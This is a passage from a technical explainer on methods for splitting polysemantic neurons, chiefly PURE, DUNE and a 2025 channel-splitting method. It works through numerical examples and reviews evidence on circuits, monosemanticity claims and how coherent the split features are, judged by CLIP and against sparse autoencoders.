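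A virtual neuron is best understood as a label for a response. Suppose PURE found two centroids for the dog-and-maze neuron, equal to the relevance vectors from the earlier table: (3, 1.6, 0, 0.35, 0.5) for dogs and (0.2, 0, 2.7, 1.75, 0.5) for mazes. A new picture of a dog behind a fence has the relevance vector (2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.4, 0.5). This vector is about 1.9 from the dog centroid and 2.7 from the maze centroid, so the dog virtual neuron gets the whole activation of 5.6, even though the corner and parallel-lines neurons supplied 2.3 of it.

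Every input also has a nearest centroid, even if it has nothing to do with either concept. A picture whose only contribution was 0.1 from the contrast neuron would count as a maze, because the maze centroid is slightly closer to zero. PURE would need a minimum activation or a maximum distance from the centroid for its labels to mean much on ordinary images.

### Two new channels and a correction

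Hesse and colleagues object that virtual neurons are not part of the network, so standard tools are hard or impossible to use on them. Feature visualization, for example, needs a number to maximize, and a nearest-centroid label does not supply one. Bağcı and colleagues make the same complaint about steering, which changes a network's output by raising or lowering selected activations. One possible workaround is to search for an image that excites the neuron while keeping its relevance vector close to one centroid, but a separate unit for each concept would be more convenient.

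The 2025 method builds such units, though only for pairs of concepts from different image classes. It first finds channels that matter to at least two classes. A channel matters to a class if it receives more than 3% of its layer's attribution to the class score on more than 75% of the training images in that class. Many of these channels respond to one concept that the classes share, such as a feature common to several breeds of dog. The method therefore keeps only channels with a similarity below 0.5 in the cosine test described earlier.

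Hesse and colleagues picked all three thresholds by hand. To choose the last one, they compared the cosine similarities with distances between the class names in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. Almost all the pairs with a similarity below 0.5 had very different meanings. This is a reasonable way to avoid splitting a channel for dogs into separate breeds. It would not help with a channel whose two concepts occur in the same class, because the method never compares images within a class.

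The method then inserts a new layer just below the layer that contains the channel. The new layer is a copy of that layer, except that three channels replace the polysemantic one. All three begin with its original incoming weights. Call the two classes A and B, and write Aᵢ and Bᵢ for the average relevance of lower channel i on each. The channel for class A loses its connection to i if

ρ · Bᵢ > Aᵢ

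where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The channel for class B loses the connection if ρ · Aᵢ > Bᵢ. A smaller ρ demands a larger difference before anything is removed.

The dog-and-maze neuron illustrates this if we treat its two relevance vectors as class averages and set ρ to 0.5. The dog channel loses the corner neuron, since 0.5 × 2.7 is more than 0, and the parallel-lines neuron, since 0.5 × 1.75 is more than 0.35. The maze channel loses fur and snout. The contrast neuron has a relevance of 0.5 for both classes, so both channels keep it.

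If the network simply added the two channels, it would count contrast twice. The third channel corrects this. It keeps only the connections that both other channels kept, and the network subtracts its output:

| | Dog image | Maze image |
|---|---|---|
| Dog channel | 5.10 | 0.70 |
| Maze channel | 0.85 | 4.95 |
| Third channel (subtracted) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Result | 5.45 | 5.15 |

The last row matches the original neuron on both images. The later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the network's predictions don't change.

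An algorithm chooses ρ for each channel by trying different values on the training images and keeping the one that maximizes the ratio of the intended channel's response to the other channel's. In the example, a ρ of 0.05 would barely separate the two channels, because it would remove only the corner neuron from the dog channel and only the snout neuron from the maze channel. Their activations on the dog image would then be 5.45 and 3.85.

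The removal rule can leave inhibitory connections, those with negative weights, in the wrong channel. Suppose that a sixth lower neuron contributes −1 on mazes and nothing on dogs. The original neuron's activation on the maze image is then 4.15. The maze channel loses this connection, because ρ · 0 is greater than −1, while the dog channel keeps it. On the maze image, the maze channel's activation therefore stays at 4.95, higher than the original neuron's, and the dog channel's falls to −0.30. The total remains correct. This may be why, in the averages Hesse and colleagues report, the new channels respond slightly more strongly than the original neuron to their own concept and slightly below zero to the other one.

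### Dividing each weight among several subunits

Bağcı and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2025 method, developed DUNE, which removes that method's need for class labels and its limit of two concepts. DUNE replaces a neuron with subunits, each with its own incoming weights.

DUNE analyzes single positions in a convolutional network, or single tokens in a vision transformer (a transformer that divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a token), rather than whole images. One photograph can therefore supply several items, perhaps for different concepts. DUNE also includes much lower activations than PURE does. In the main experiment, on a vision transformer called DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues sampled two tokens from each ImageNet training image, about 2.6 million in all, and used the 400,000 that activated each neuron most strongly, nearly a sixth of the sample.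 A concept that activates the neuron only moderately is more likely to appear among these tokens than among the top 100 images.

For each selected item, DUNE multiplies the neuron's incoming weights by the activations they act on. The result, which Bağcı and colleagues call a contribution vector, is the weight-times-input relevance vector from the five-input example. DUNE then rescales every contribution vector to length 1, so that the clustering depends on which lower neurons were involved and not on how strongly they responded. The published description of PURE doesn't include this step, which probably matters less for PURE because a neuron's top 100 activations tend to be similar in size.

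DUNE clusters the vectors with HDBSCAN, which looks for regions where many vectors lie close together. HDBSCAN leaves isolated vectors unclustered and gives each of the others a probability of belonging to its cluster. DUNE then averages the vectors in each cluster, weighted by these probabilities, and rescales the average to length 1 to get one representative vector per concept. If HDBSCAN finds only one cluster, DUNE leaves the neuron unchanged.

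HDBSCAN has the advantage over k-means of finding the number of clusters itself, but that number still depends on the settings. By default, a cluster must contain at least 1,000 items, and a lower minimum gives more, smaller clusters. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted this minimum, or the number of items, until the total number of subunits matched the size of the sparse autoencoders used for comparison. In the main experiment, this meant an average of eight subunits per neuron. In a smaller configuration with 60,000 items per neuron, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons. Because these figures depend on the settings, they don't measure how many concepts the network contains.

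The next step divides the weights. For each lower neuron, DUNE compares the absolute values of its entries in the representative vectors. It looks for the smallest group of top-scoring concepts that satisfies

ρ · (lowest score inside the group) > (highest score outside the group)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If there is such a group, its subunits share the weight equally and the others get none. Otherwise, all the subunits share it equally. Often the group will contain one concept, which then gets the whole weight.

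For the dog-and-maze neuron, suppose that the representatives point in the same directions as the two relevance vectors. With ρ = 0.5, DUNE divides the weights as follows:

| Input neuron | Dog score | Maze score | Weight in dog subunit | Weight in maze subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.87 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Snout | 0.46 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Corner | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Parallel lines | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.7 |
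| Contrast | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the dog image, the dog subunit's activation is 3 + 1.6 + 0.25 = 4.85 and the maze subunit's is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, for a total of 5.45. On the maze image, their activations are 0.45 and 4.70, for a total of 5.15. The 2025 method would give the same values if we subtracted half of its third channel from each of the other two, so halving the shared weights makes the third channel unnecessary.

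A weight can go to a group of more than one concept only when there are at least three clusters. Suppose that the neuron also responded to radiators, with a score of 0.60 for parallel lines. That weight would not go to radiators alone, since 0.5 × 0.60 is less than the maze's 0.54. It would go to radiators and mazes together, because 0.5 × 0.54 is more than the dog's 0.10. Each of their subunits would get a weight of 0.35.

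DUNE chooses ρ separately for each neuron from 20 values between 0.05 and 1. For each value, it builds the subunits and measures how much more strongly each subunit responds to its own cluster than the other subunits do. It then keeps the value with the largest average difference. In the example, every candidate from 0.20 to 0.90 divides the weights the same way. Real neurons evidently vary more, as their chosen values cover the whole range.

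Because the rule uses absolute values, DUNE treats inhibition differently from the 2025 method. DUNE would assign the sixth neuron, which contributes −1 on mazes, to the maze subunit, lowering that subunit's activation on the maze image from 4.70 to 3.70. This seems more natural because the inhibition is part of how the neuron being split responds to mazes.

DUNE also divides the neuron's bias among the subunits. Each subunit's share is the fraction of each incoming weight it received, averaged over all the lower neurons. In the five-input example, the dog subunit has fractions of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, so it gets half the bias. A bias of 1 would raise the subunits to 5.35 and 1.10 on the dog image, for a total of 6.45. The average counts a tiny weight as much as a large one, so the split is a convention and only weak evidence of which concept the bias serves.

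Subunits can divide a response between concepts, whereas a virtual neuron gives the whole response a single label. For the dog behind the fence, the dog subunit has an activation of 3.05 and the maze subunit 2.55. A researcher can also inspect, visualize or switch off either subunit. Processing a single DINOv2 layer takes about 26 to 30 hours on one GPU, although Bağcı and colleagues say that they did not optimize the code. DUNE also treats every neuron separately, so subunits from different neurons may represent the same concept.

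A neuron can have clear clusters and still not split cleanly under DUNE. A subunit can separate two concepts only if they use different lower neurons, whereas clusters can also differ in the *proportions* in which they use the same ones. Suppose that a neuron has two inputs, with contributions of (4, 2) for one concept and (2, 4) for the other. PURE could easily tell these apart. DUNE can either share both weights, which makes the subunits identical, or give one input to each subunit. In the second case, the first subunit has an activation of 4 on its own concept and 2 on the other, so it is still polysemantic.

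### What exact reconstruction proves

The subunits add up to the original neuron because a weighted sum can be divided in any way without changing the total. If *W* is the neuron's list of incoming weights, *q* the lower layer's activations and *b* the bias, and if subunit *c* has weights *w*(*c*) and bias *b*(*c*), then

Σ [*w*(*c*) · *q* + *b*(*c*)] = [Σ *w*(*c*)] · *q* + Σ *b*(*c*) = *W* · *q* + *b*

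The sums run over the subunits. The last step holds for every input, including inputs that DUNE never used for clustering, because it depends only on the subunits' weights adding up to *W* and their biases to *b*.

The equation describes the neuron's total before any activation function. Applying a ReLU to each subunit separately can give a different total. Suppose the dog-and-maze neuron has a bias of −2, so its total on the dog image is 3.45. Each subunit gets half of the bias, which leaves 3.85 for the dog subunit and −0.40 for the maze subunit. These add up to 3.45, but if a ReLU first turned −0.40 into 0, the total would be 3.85. The network therefore has to add the subunits before applying the ReLU.

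This limits how one can interpret a subunit. Its activation can be negative, which Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge may make some subunits harder to interpret. It can also be strongly positive while the original neuron is inactive, because another subunit cancels it. The later layers receive only the sum of the subunits, so they process the mixed signal as before.

The ReLU issue doesn't arise in the DINOv2 experiments because DUNE splits the outputs of an MLP block's last linear layer, which has no activation function after it. The method currently covers linear layers and convolutions that process one position at a time. Bağcı and colleagues leave attention heads to future work.

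Within these limits, exact reconstruction is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct imperfectly. But it is not evidence that the split is right, because every division of the weights also reconstructs the neuron exactly. We could give fur, corner and half of contrast to one subunit, and snout, parallel lines and the other half of contrast to a second. Their activations would be 3.25 and 2.20 on the dog image, and 3.15 and 2.00 on the maze image. These add up to the neuron's original activations of 5.45 and 5.15, but each subunit responds almost equally to dogs and mazes, so the split has not separated the two concepts.

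The equation also permits subunits that respond to inputs that don't affect the original neuron. One subunit could have a weight of +5 from a neuron that detects sky, and the other a weight of −5. The two would cancel, and the reconstruction would still be exact. DUNE rules this out by keeping each subunit's weight between zero and the original weight. This constraint prevents some bad splits, but it still allows the useless division above.

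Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction is exact whatever the clustering settings, and they include a control that divides each neuron's weights at random. The random subunits reconstruct the network perfectly but do much worse on coherence, so the evidence that DUNE has found the right concepts must come from the coherence scores. The perfect faithfulness score in their comparison with sparse autoencoders shows only that the weights were divided without loss.

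The guarantee also no longer holds once someone changes a subunit. Switching off the dog subunit on the dog image would lower the neuron's activation from 5.45 to 0.60. The equation gives the new activation correctly, but we can't use it to predict whether the rest of the network would then behave as if the dog were gone.

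## When one circuit per concept should hold, and when it should fail

The relevance vectors for two concepts overlap only where the same lower neuron contributes to both. Write wᵢ for the weight from lower neuron i, and aᵢ and bᵢ for its activations on a dog image and a maze image. The cosine similarity of the two relevance vectors is the sum

Σᵢ wᵢ² aᵢ bᵢ

divided by the lengths of the vectors. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so the sum is zero only if no lower neuron with a nonzero weight is active on both images. The central hypothesis therefore requires dogs and mazes to share few active neurons in the layer below.

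### Why concepts that share a neuron may have separate causes

The best argument for the hypothesis starts with which concepts share a neuron. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. In incidental interference, the features rarely or never occur in the same input, so the network can use the same dimensions for both and rely on context to tell them apart. The paper's example is marine biology and abstract algebra. In structural interference, features share dimensions because they are related, like the days of the week.

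Tracing works better when a neuron's two concepts rarely appear in the same photograph, for two reasons. First, a photograph containing both has a relevance vector close to the sum of the vectors for each concept, so (3, 0) and (0, 3) become (3, 3), which is equally close to both clusters. The fewer such photographs there are, the easier the clusters are to separate. Second, concepts that rarely appear together tend to come from different kinds of scene. Lipsticks appear with faces and boars with undergrowth, so even the backgrounds activate different lower neurons.

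There is some evidence that mixed responses are rare in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

The argument is weaker for structural interference. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from a general weekday neuron on both Monday and Tuesday, and 1 from a neuron specific to each day. The relevance vectors are (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.9. But Ivanov and colleagues regard this kind of sharing as meaningful because it reflects how the concepts relate, so leaving the neuron whole would arguably be right.

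A harder problem arises when the layer below also saves space by combining concepts in one neuron. If lipsticks and boars can share a neuron because they rarely appear together, they can share one in the layer below for the same reason. How often this happens depends on how networks distribute concepts among neurons. Suppose the layer below spreads 3,000 concepts at random over 1,000 neurons, three to a neuron. Lipsticks and boars then have only a 2 in 2,999 chance of sharing a neuron there, even if they share one in the layer above. If networks group concepts by similarity instead, a pair that shares a neuron in one layer will probably share one in the layer below too.

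### When a lower neuron already mixes the concepts

Suppose the dog-and-maze neuron has a single input with a weight of 1, and this input has an activation of 3 on dogs and 3 on mazes. Both relevance vectors are (3), so no clustering method can separate them. Polysemantic neurons in the lower layer make tracing fail only when they mix the same two concepts. If one responds to dogs and clocks and another to mazes and boats, the vectors are still (3, 0) and (0, 3).

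Partial mixing can also mislead k-means. Suppose the mixed neuron's contribution varies between images, while one lower neuron contributes 1 for dogs only and another contributes 1 for mazes only. Two dog images might have the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0), and two maze images (2, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 1). k-means minimises the total squared distance from the points to their group's centre, so it would group these images by strength, for a total of 2, rather than by concept, for a total of 9. Rescaling every vector to length 1, as DUNE does, gives grouping by concept the lower total, about 0.07 compared with 0.24 for grouping by strength.

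Tracing further back helps if the concepts were separate in an earlier layer. If the mixed neuron receives 3 from a fur neuron on dogs and 3 from a corner neuron on mazes, the vectors two layers back are (3, 0) and (0, 3). In most blocks of a ResNet, the shortcut adds each channel of the block's input to the same channel of its output, so a channel's mixture can come from several blocks earlier. But tracing further back also picks up more differences unrelated to the concept, such as the dog's position in SpRAy's pixel heatmaps.

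A longer trace also provides only labels, which PURE could use to sort the neuron's responses. But DUNE has to divide the weight from the mixed neuron, and halving it gives two subunits that each have an activation of 1.5 on both dogs and mazes. Splitting the mixed neuron first would not be enough, because the next layer would still receive only the sum of that neuron's subunits.

Theory gives some idea of how many concepts a layer can represent with a given number of dimensions. One dimension can store two features if one takes positive values and the other negative. As the features become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear readout that works for every combination of features needs a layer width that grows nearly with the square of the number of features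 present at once. More complex sparse decoders need a width only roughly proportional to that number.

Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of simple true-or-false tasks. A network of fixed depth that can compute any task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. This suggests, but does not establish, that inherited mixtures are more common where layers pass features along than where they compute new ones. The result concerns how many neurons a layer needs, not which concepts share a neuron.

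### One concept with several causes

The opposite error occurs when one concept reaches the neuron by two routes. Suppose a dog neuron takes input from a face neuron and a flank neuron, each with a weight of 1. A dog seen from the front gives contributions of (5, 0), and a dog seen from the side gives (0, 5). Their cosine similarity is 0, so any of the clustering methods would probably split them into two concepts. The crops would seem to support the split, because front views look more like each other than like side views.

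Shone and Dunlap give a real example from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron adds "John" to the output both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Clustering by cause would probably separate the two contexts, but someone interested in what the neuron does would want to keep them together because its effect is the same in both.

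Whole tasks can also have several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this with four simple tasks in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one of the boxes. They wrote variants of each task that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant by keeping the 5% of connections with the highest attributions. They then tested each circuit on other variants. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

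Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The one-way failures are hard to interpret because one mechanism may include the other. Even so, what a person considers one task can evidently involve several circuits in a model.

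### One pattern behind unlike examples

This all assumes that a researcher can tell whether two reference inputs are related. Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers have often got this wrong. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata says he looked at the pictures again and saw that the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

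Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting a narrow pattern and picks up related ones during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

He has two main lines of evidence. When he trained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, but the same size and data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things to save space. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job,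 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation range.)

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit preliminary, and says the percentages depend on how one defines "one thing". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Comparing the audit with Cammarata's 2023 project, which found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, is also misleading because that project studied a different model, GPT-2 XL. His new estimate for a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons is about 70%, according to Hindustan Times.

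People can also easily invent a common theme for almost any two pictures after seeing them. The V-shape explanation is more convincing because it predicts which other pictures should excite the neuron and which should not. Another of Cammarata's neurons responded to "pr" and, seemingly at random, to encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* raised the more awkward possibility that the unifying concept is one that people don't have.

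Relevance vectors could help to test these explanations. Suppose that the V-shape neuron receives 3 from each of two slanted-edge neurons on both cats and cars, plus 0.5 from fur on cats and 0.5 from metal on cars. The vectors are (3, 3, 0.5, 0) and (3, 3, 0, 0.5), with a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the causes are almost the same. Unfortunately, a mixed lower neuron would also make the vectors similar:

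| | Similar relevance vectors | Different relevance vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One concept | V shapes in cats and cars | Dogs seen from the front and from the side |
| Two concepts | Dogs and mazes through a mixed lower neuron | Dogs and mazes through separate lower neurons |

Clustering can distinguish the columns but not the rows, and a researcher wants to know the row. The "do it yourself" neuron probably belongs in the top right cell, because the phrase and the fragment "iy" reach it through different words.

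Cammarata's figures are also hard to reconcile with DUNE's. He finds one main job in about 90% of Qwen's neuron poles, while DUNE split 88% of the neurons in its smaller DINOv2 run. The models and criteria are very different, but if both figures are typical, many of DUNE's subunits must represent variants of one concept. In those cases, splitting describes the neuron in more detail but doesn't separate distinct concepts.

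### Do different tasks use different circuits?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five language models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. They computed attributions with EAP-IG, a gradient method, and RelP, which is based on LRP. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of the model's parts with the highest attributions. They did this separately for large components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of its prompts.

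The large components were consistent across a task's prompts but not specific to the task. The task's circuit made up a median of 89% of each prompt's own circuit with EAP-IG, and 78% with RelP. But switching off another task's circuit lowered accuracy nearly as much as switching off the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP.

Individual neurons showed the reverse pattern. Switching off a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than switching off another task's neurons, and circuits overlapped only between closely related tasks. But the neurons that recurred across a task's prompts made up only about 4% of each prompt's circuit.

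This evidence only partly supports splitting methods, which trace to individual neurons or channels. Different tasks do seem to depend on different neurons, as the hypothesis requires. But the claim that one concept has one circuit looks much less secure, since two prompts for the same task share few of their top neurons. The 4% figure may exaggerate the problem, because 4% of a prompt's circuit is still roughly a thousand neurons in models of this size, and removing them substantially reduced performance on most tasks. If those neurons also have the largest scores, they could keep a cluster together even when thousands of lower-scoring neurons vary. Tasks are also much broader than the concepts on one neuron, and these circuits explain the model's answer, not a single neuron's activation.

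The result also depends on the tracing method. For large components, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit) of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A neuron's upstream circuit may therefore change more with the method than with the concept.

Rai and colleagues found stronger separation between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Li and Subramani removed whole components, which many tasks need, while Rai and colleagues tested whether a small set of connections was enough to perform a task. Two tasks can depend on the same MLP block and still use different connections to it.

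### Failures that remain when the causes are separate

Even if every concept on a neuron has its own circuit, splitting that neuron won't recover a feature spread over many others. Suppose a feature adds 1 to each of 100 neurons, and unrelated activity in each neuron varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. In any one neuron, the feature is no larger than the noise. When all 100 neurons are summed, the feature adds 100, while the noise has a standard deviation of only √100 = 10. A later layer could easily detect the feature from this sum, but a perfect split of any one neuron would capture only a hundredth of it.

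The same difficulty can arise across layers. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in six layers that share a function, which survives the loss of any one of them. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda has a related worry about Cammarata's programme, which is that a neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different, and possibly dangerous, when a neuron for socks is also active.

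A concept can also be missing from the reference inputs. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 5 and 8 on 1,000 dog images and between 2 and 4 on 1,000 mazes. The 100 images that activate it most are all dogs, so PURE would divide the dogs into two groups and miss the mazes, which are half of the images that activate the neuron.

How much this matters depends on what causes the weaker responses. Cammarata says that it is mostly things related to the neuron's main concept. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. If that is typical, looking only at the strongest inputs gives too narrow a picture of the neuron but seldom misses an unrelated concept.

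K-means can make a single group look like two. If the fur neuron contributes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on six dog images and nothing else varies, k-means with two clusters puts the first three images in one and the last three in the other. The total squared distance to the centres falls from 17.5 with one cluster to 4 with two, a drop of 77%, even though there is no gap in the data. A large drop is therefore poor evidence that the clusters are real.

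Rai and colleagues cluster prompts by the attributions of the model's connections, but treat the clusters only as hypotheses about different mechanisms. To test these, they find a circuit for each cluster and check whether the circuits explain different prompts. A similar check on the six dogs would find the same fur neuron behind both clusters.

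## Do the split features look coherent in image models?

If a method has split a neuron correctly, the images assigned to each part should share a concept. A person could check this for a few neurons, but a layer can contain thousands, so researchers usually use a second model to check. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to test PURE. Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE with several scores, including one from models that compare grids of images and explain their choice in words.

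### Testing PURE's clusters with CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues studied the second-to-last layer of three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101). Their CLIP test used 100 cropped reference images for each neuron. They also darkened the irrelevant parts of each crop for the paper's figures, but not for the test, because CLIP might handle partly blackened images badly.

After PURE sorts the crops into clusters, two average distances between their CLIP vectors summarize the result. The intra-cluster distance is the average over pairs of crops in the same cluster, and the inter-cluster distance is the average over pairs in different clusters. Suppose a neuron has two lipstick crops at a distance of 2 from each other, two boar crops at a distance of 4, and a distance of 9 between any lipstick and any boar. The correct split, with the lipsticks in one cluster and the boars in the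 other, has an intra-cluster distance of 3 and an inter-cluster distance of 9. A split that puts one lipstick and one boar in each cluster has an intra-cluster distance of 9 and an inter-cluster distance of 6.

The paper compares PURE with two other ways of sorting the same image crops. One, from O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), clusters the activations of the neuron's own layer. The other clusters features from DINOv2, a vision model that groups pictures well by appearance, and serves as a near-ideal reference. With two clusters per neuron on ResNet-101, PURE separated the crops better than activation clustering and almost as well as DINOv2. PURE also beat activation clustering on the other two networks, with two to five clusters per neuron.

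PURE did well to come close to DINOv2, because DINOv2 had the advantage of using the same crops as CLIP, while PURE computed its relevance vectors on the full photographs. Activation clustering also used the full photographs, and the cropping probably put it at a disadvantage, because activations can group two images by a background that is cropped out of CLIP's input. That disadvantage is fair if the goal is to find out what activated the neuron.

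Using more clusters generally reduced the distances within clusters, but this is weak evidence of purer features, since smaller groups of similar pictures are nearly always tighter. The distance between clusters often fell too, which is more informative, because a third or fourth cluster that lies close to the others probably came from splitting a single concept. Dreyer and colleagues conclude from this that most of the neurons are fairly monosemantic.

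They also ran a test that doesn't involve clustering. For each neuron, they measured the distance between every pair of its top 50 images separately with CLIP, relevance vectors and activations. On all three networks, the CLIP distances correlated more strongly with the relevance distances than with the activation distances.

However, they seem to have pooled the pairs from all the neurons, which can produce a correlation that only reflects differences between neurons. Suppose that one neuron's images all look alike and have similar relevance vectors, while another neuron's images vary in both respects. The distances between images would then correlate with the distances between relevance vectors, even if the relevance vectors were no help in telling which of a *single* neuron's images belong together. A separate correlation for each neuron would be a better test of splitting.

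### When CLIP and the clusters disagree

PURE's clusters sometimes follow the classifier's labels instead of the neuron's concepts. Many of the reference images for neuron #614 come from the class "lacewing", an insect, and many of those for neuron #1055 come from the class "buckeye", a nut. Images of the same class have such similar relevance vectors that k-means puts that class in one cluster and everything else in the other, whereas CLIP groups the crops differently. Activation clustering has the same problem with both neurons and with #143 (custard apples) and #385 (shoji, or Japanese paper screens). This may be partly because the clustering uses the second-to-last layer, just before the network outputs a class, where images of one class should already have similar representations. Dreyer and colleagues did not test earlier layers.

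In other cases, CLIP's grouping may be wrong. One example is neuron #271, which appears to detect triangular shapes in toy windmills and dogs' ears. Another is neuron #1032, which seems to respond to lines spreading out from a centre. CLIP groups this neuron's images by the object they show, putting the dogs together. A method that kept all the radiating lines in one cluster would describe the neuron better but get a worse score.

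Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the goal is to separate images that look different to people or images that the network treats as different. CLIP can only help with the first. The two goals probably coincide most of the time for neurons that respond to objects, but they evidently don't for neurons that respond to abstract shapes.

### Counting polysemantic neurons

Dreyer and colleagues estimate that a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons are polysemantic. They based this estimate on CLIP's grouping of the crops, not on PURE's clusters, so it shares CLIP's tendency to group by object. It also misses neurons such as #1177, which apparently has three concepts, so splitting its crops into two clusters barely reduces the distances.

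The estimate also needs a cutoff, because k-means splits images into two groups even when there is no gap between them, as with the six dog images in the earlier example. "A few hundred" is the number of neurons whose two groups are clearly separate, but there is no natural boundary between these neurons and the rest.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to make such judgments more rigorous by comparing every neuron with chance. Their Polysemanticity Index (PSI) does not trace causes. It takes the 50 image patches that most excite a channel, clusters their CLIP vectors into two to five groups, and computes three scores:

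- **Separability.** For each patch, *a* is the average distance to the rest of its cluster and *b* the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is the average of (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two.
- **Class alignment.** This measures how much a patch's cluster reveals about the class of the image it came from, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **Nameability.** CLIP compares the average patch in each cluster with 1,602 short text prompts. The score is the gap between the best match and the second-best, averaged over the clusters.

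They then recompute each score on 20 randomized versions of the data and convert the difference between the real score and the random ones into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The PSI is the product of the three numbers, so a channel needs to do well on all of them to get a high PSI.

As described, the calibration of the separability score cannot work. The randomized data are the same vectors after a random rotation, which preserves the distances between them. The clusters therefore stay intact, and a real channel should score about the same as its own randomized versions. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that this score distinguishes real channels from random ones perfectly in the network's last stage. Perhaps their code differs from the paper's description. The nameability score never compares the clusters with each other, so a channel with two clusters of dog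 pictures that both clearly match "dog" gets a high score even though both clusters show the same concept.

Gupta and Kumar's main conclusion is that polysemanticity increases with depth. In a ResNet-50, channels in the last stage had much higher PSI than those in the stage before, and the median channel in the last stage scored higher than three quarters of the earlier ones. But the earlier channels respond to things like fur and stripes, while the later ones respond to dog faces and car wheels, which are easier to name and more closely tied to a class. Two of the three scores increase with these properties, so the trend could appear even if channels at both depths combined equally many unrelated concepts. The rankings are also unstable. The rankings from 40 and 50 patches had a correlation of only about 0.42, and the nameability scores from two different text encoders had a correlation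 of 0.21.

They also tested the clusters by editing images, using ten high-scoring channels from the last stage. In each image, they replaced the patch that activated the channel most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15 relative to the channel's usual range. Patches from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron lowered it. Pasting a same-cluster patch elsewhere in the image had almost no effect at the original position.

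The clusters evidently differ in a way that affects the channel. But patches from the other cluster lowered the activation, which is odd because the patches in both clusters were among the 50 that excited the channel most. One of the high-scoring channels responds to column-like structures and to foliage, so it should stay active when foliage replaces a column. Perhaps these channels also depend on the surroundings, which a patch of the same kind fits better. The experiment changes the image rather than the earlier neurons, so it cannot show that the two responses have different causes.

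### DUNE against sparse autoencoders

DUNE's main test used DINOv2 again, this time as the network to be split. Bağcı and colleagues divided the 768 neurons in the last layer of the ViT-B/14 version into about eight times as many subunits. They compared the subunits with the original neurons, seven kinds of sparse autoencoder, and several simpler or related methods. The autoencoders also had eight times as many features as the layer has neurons. For each kind of autoencoder, the researchers tried 9 to 27 combinations of training settings and chose among them by reconstruction and sparsity, not coherence.

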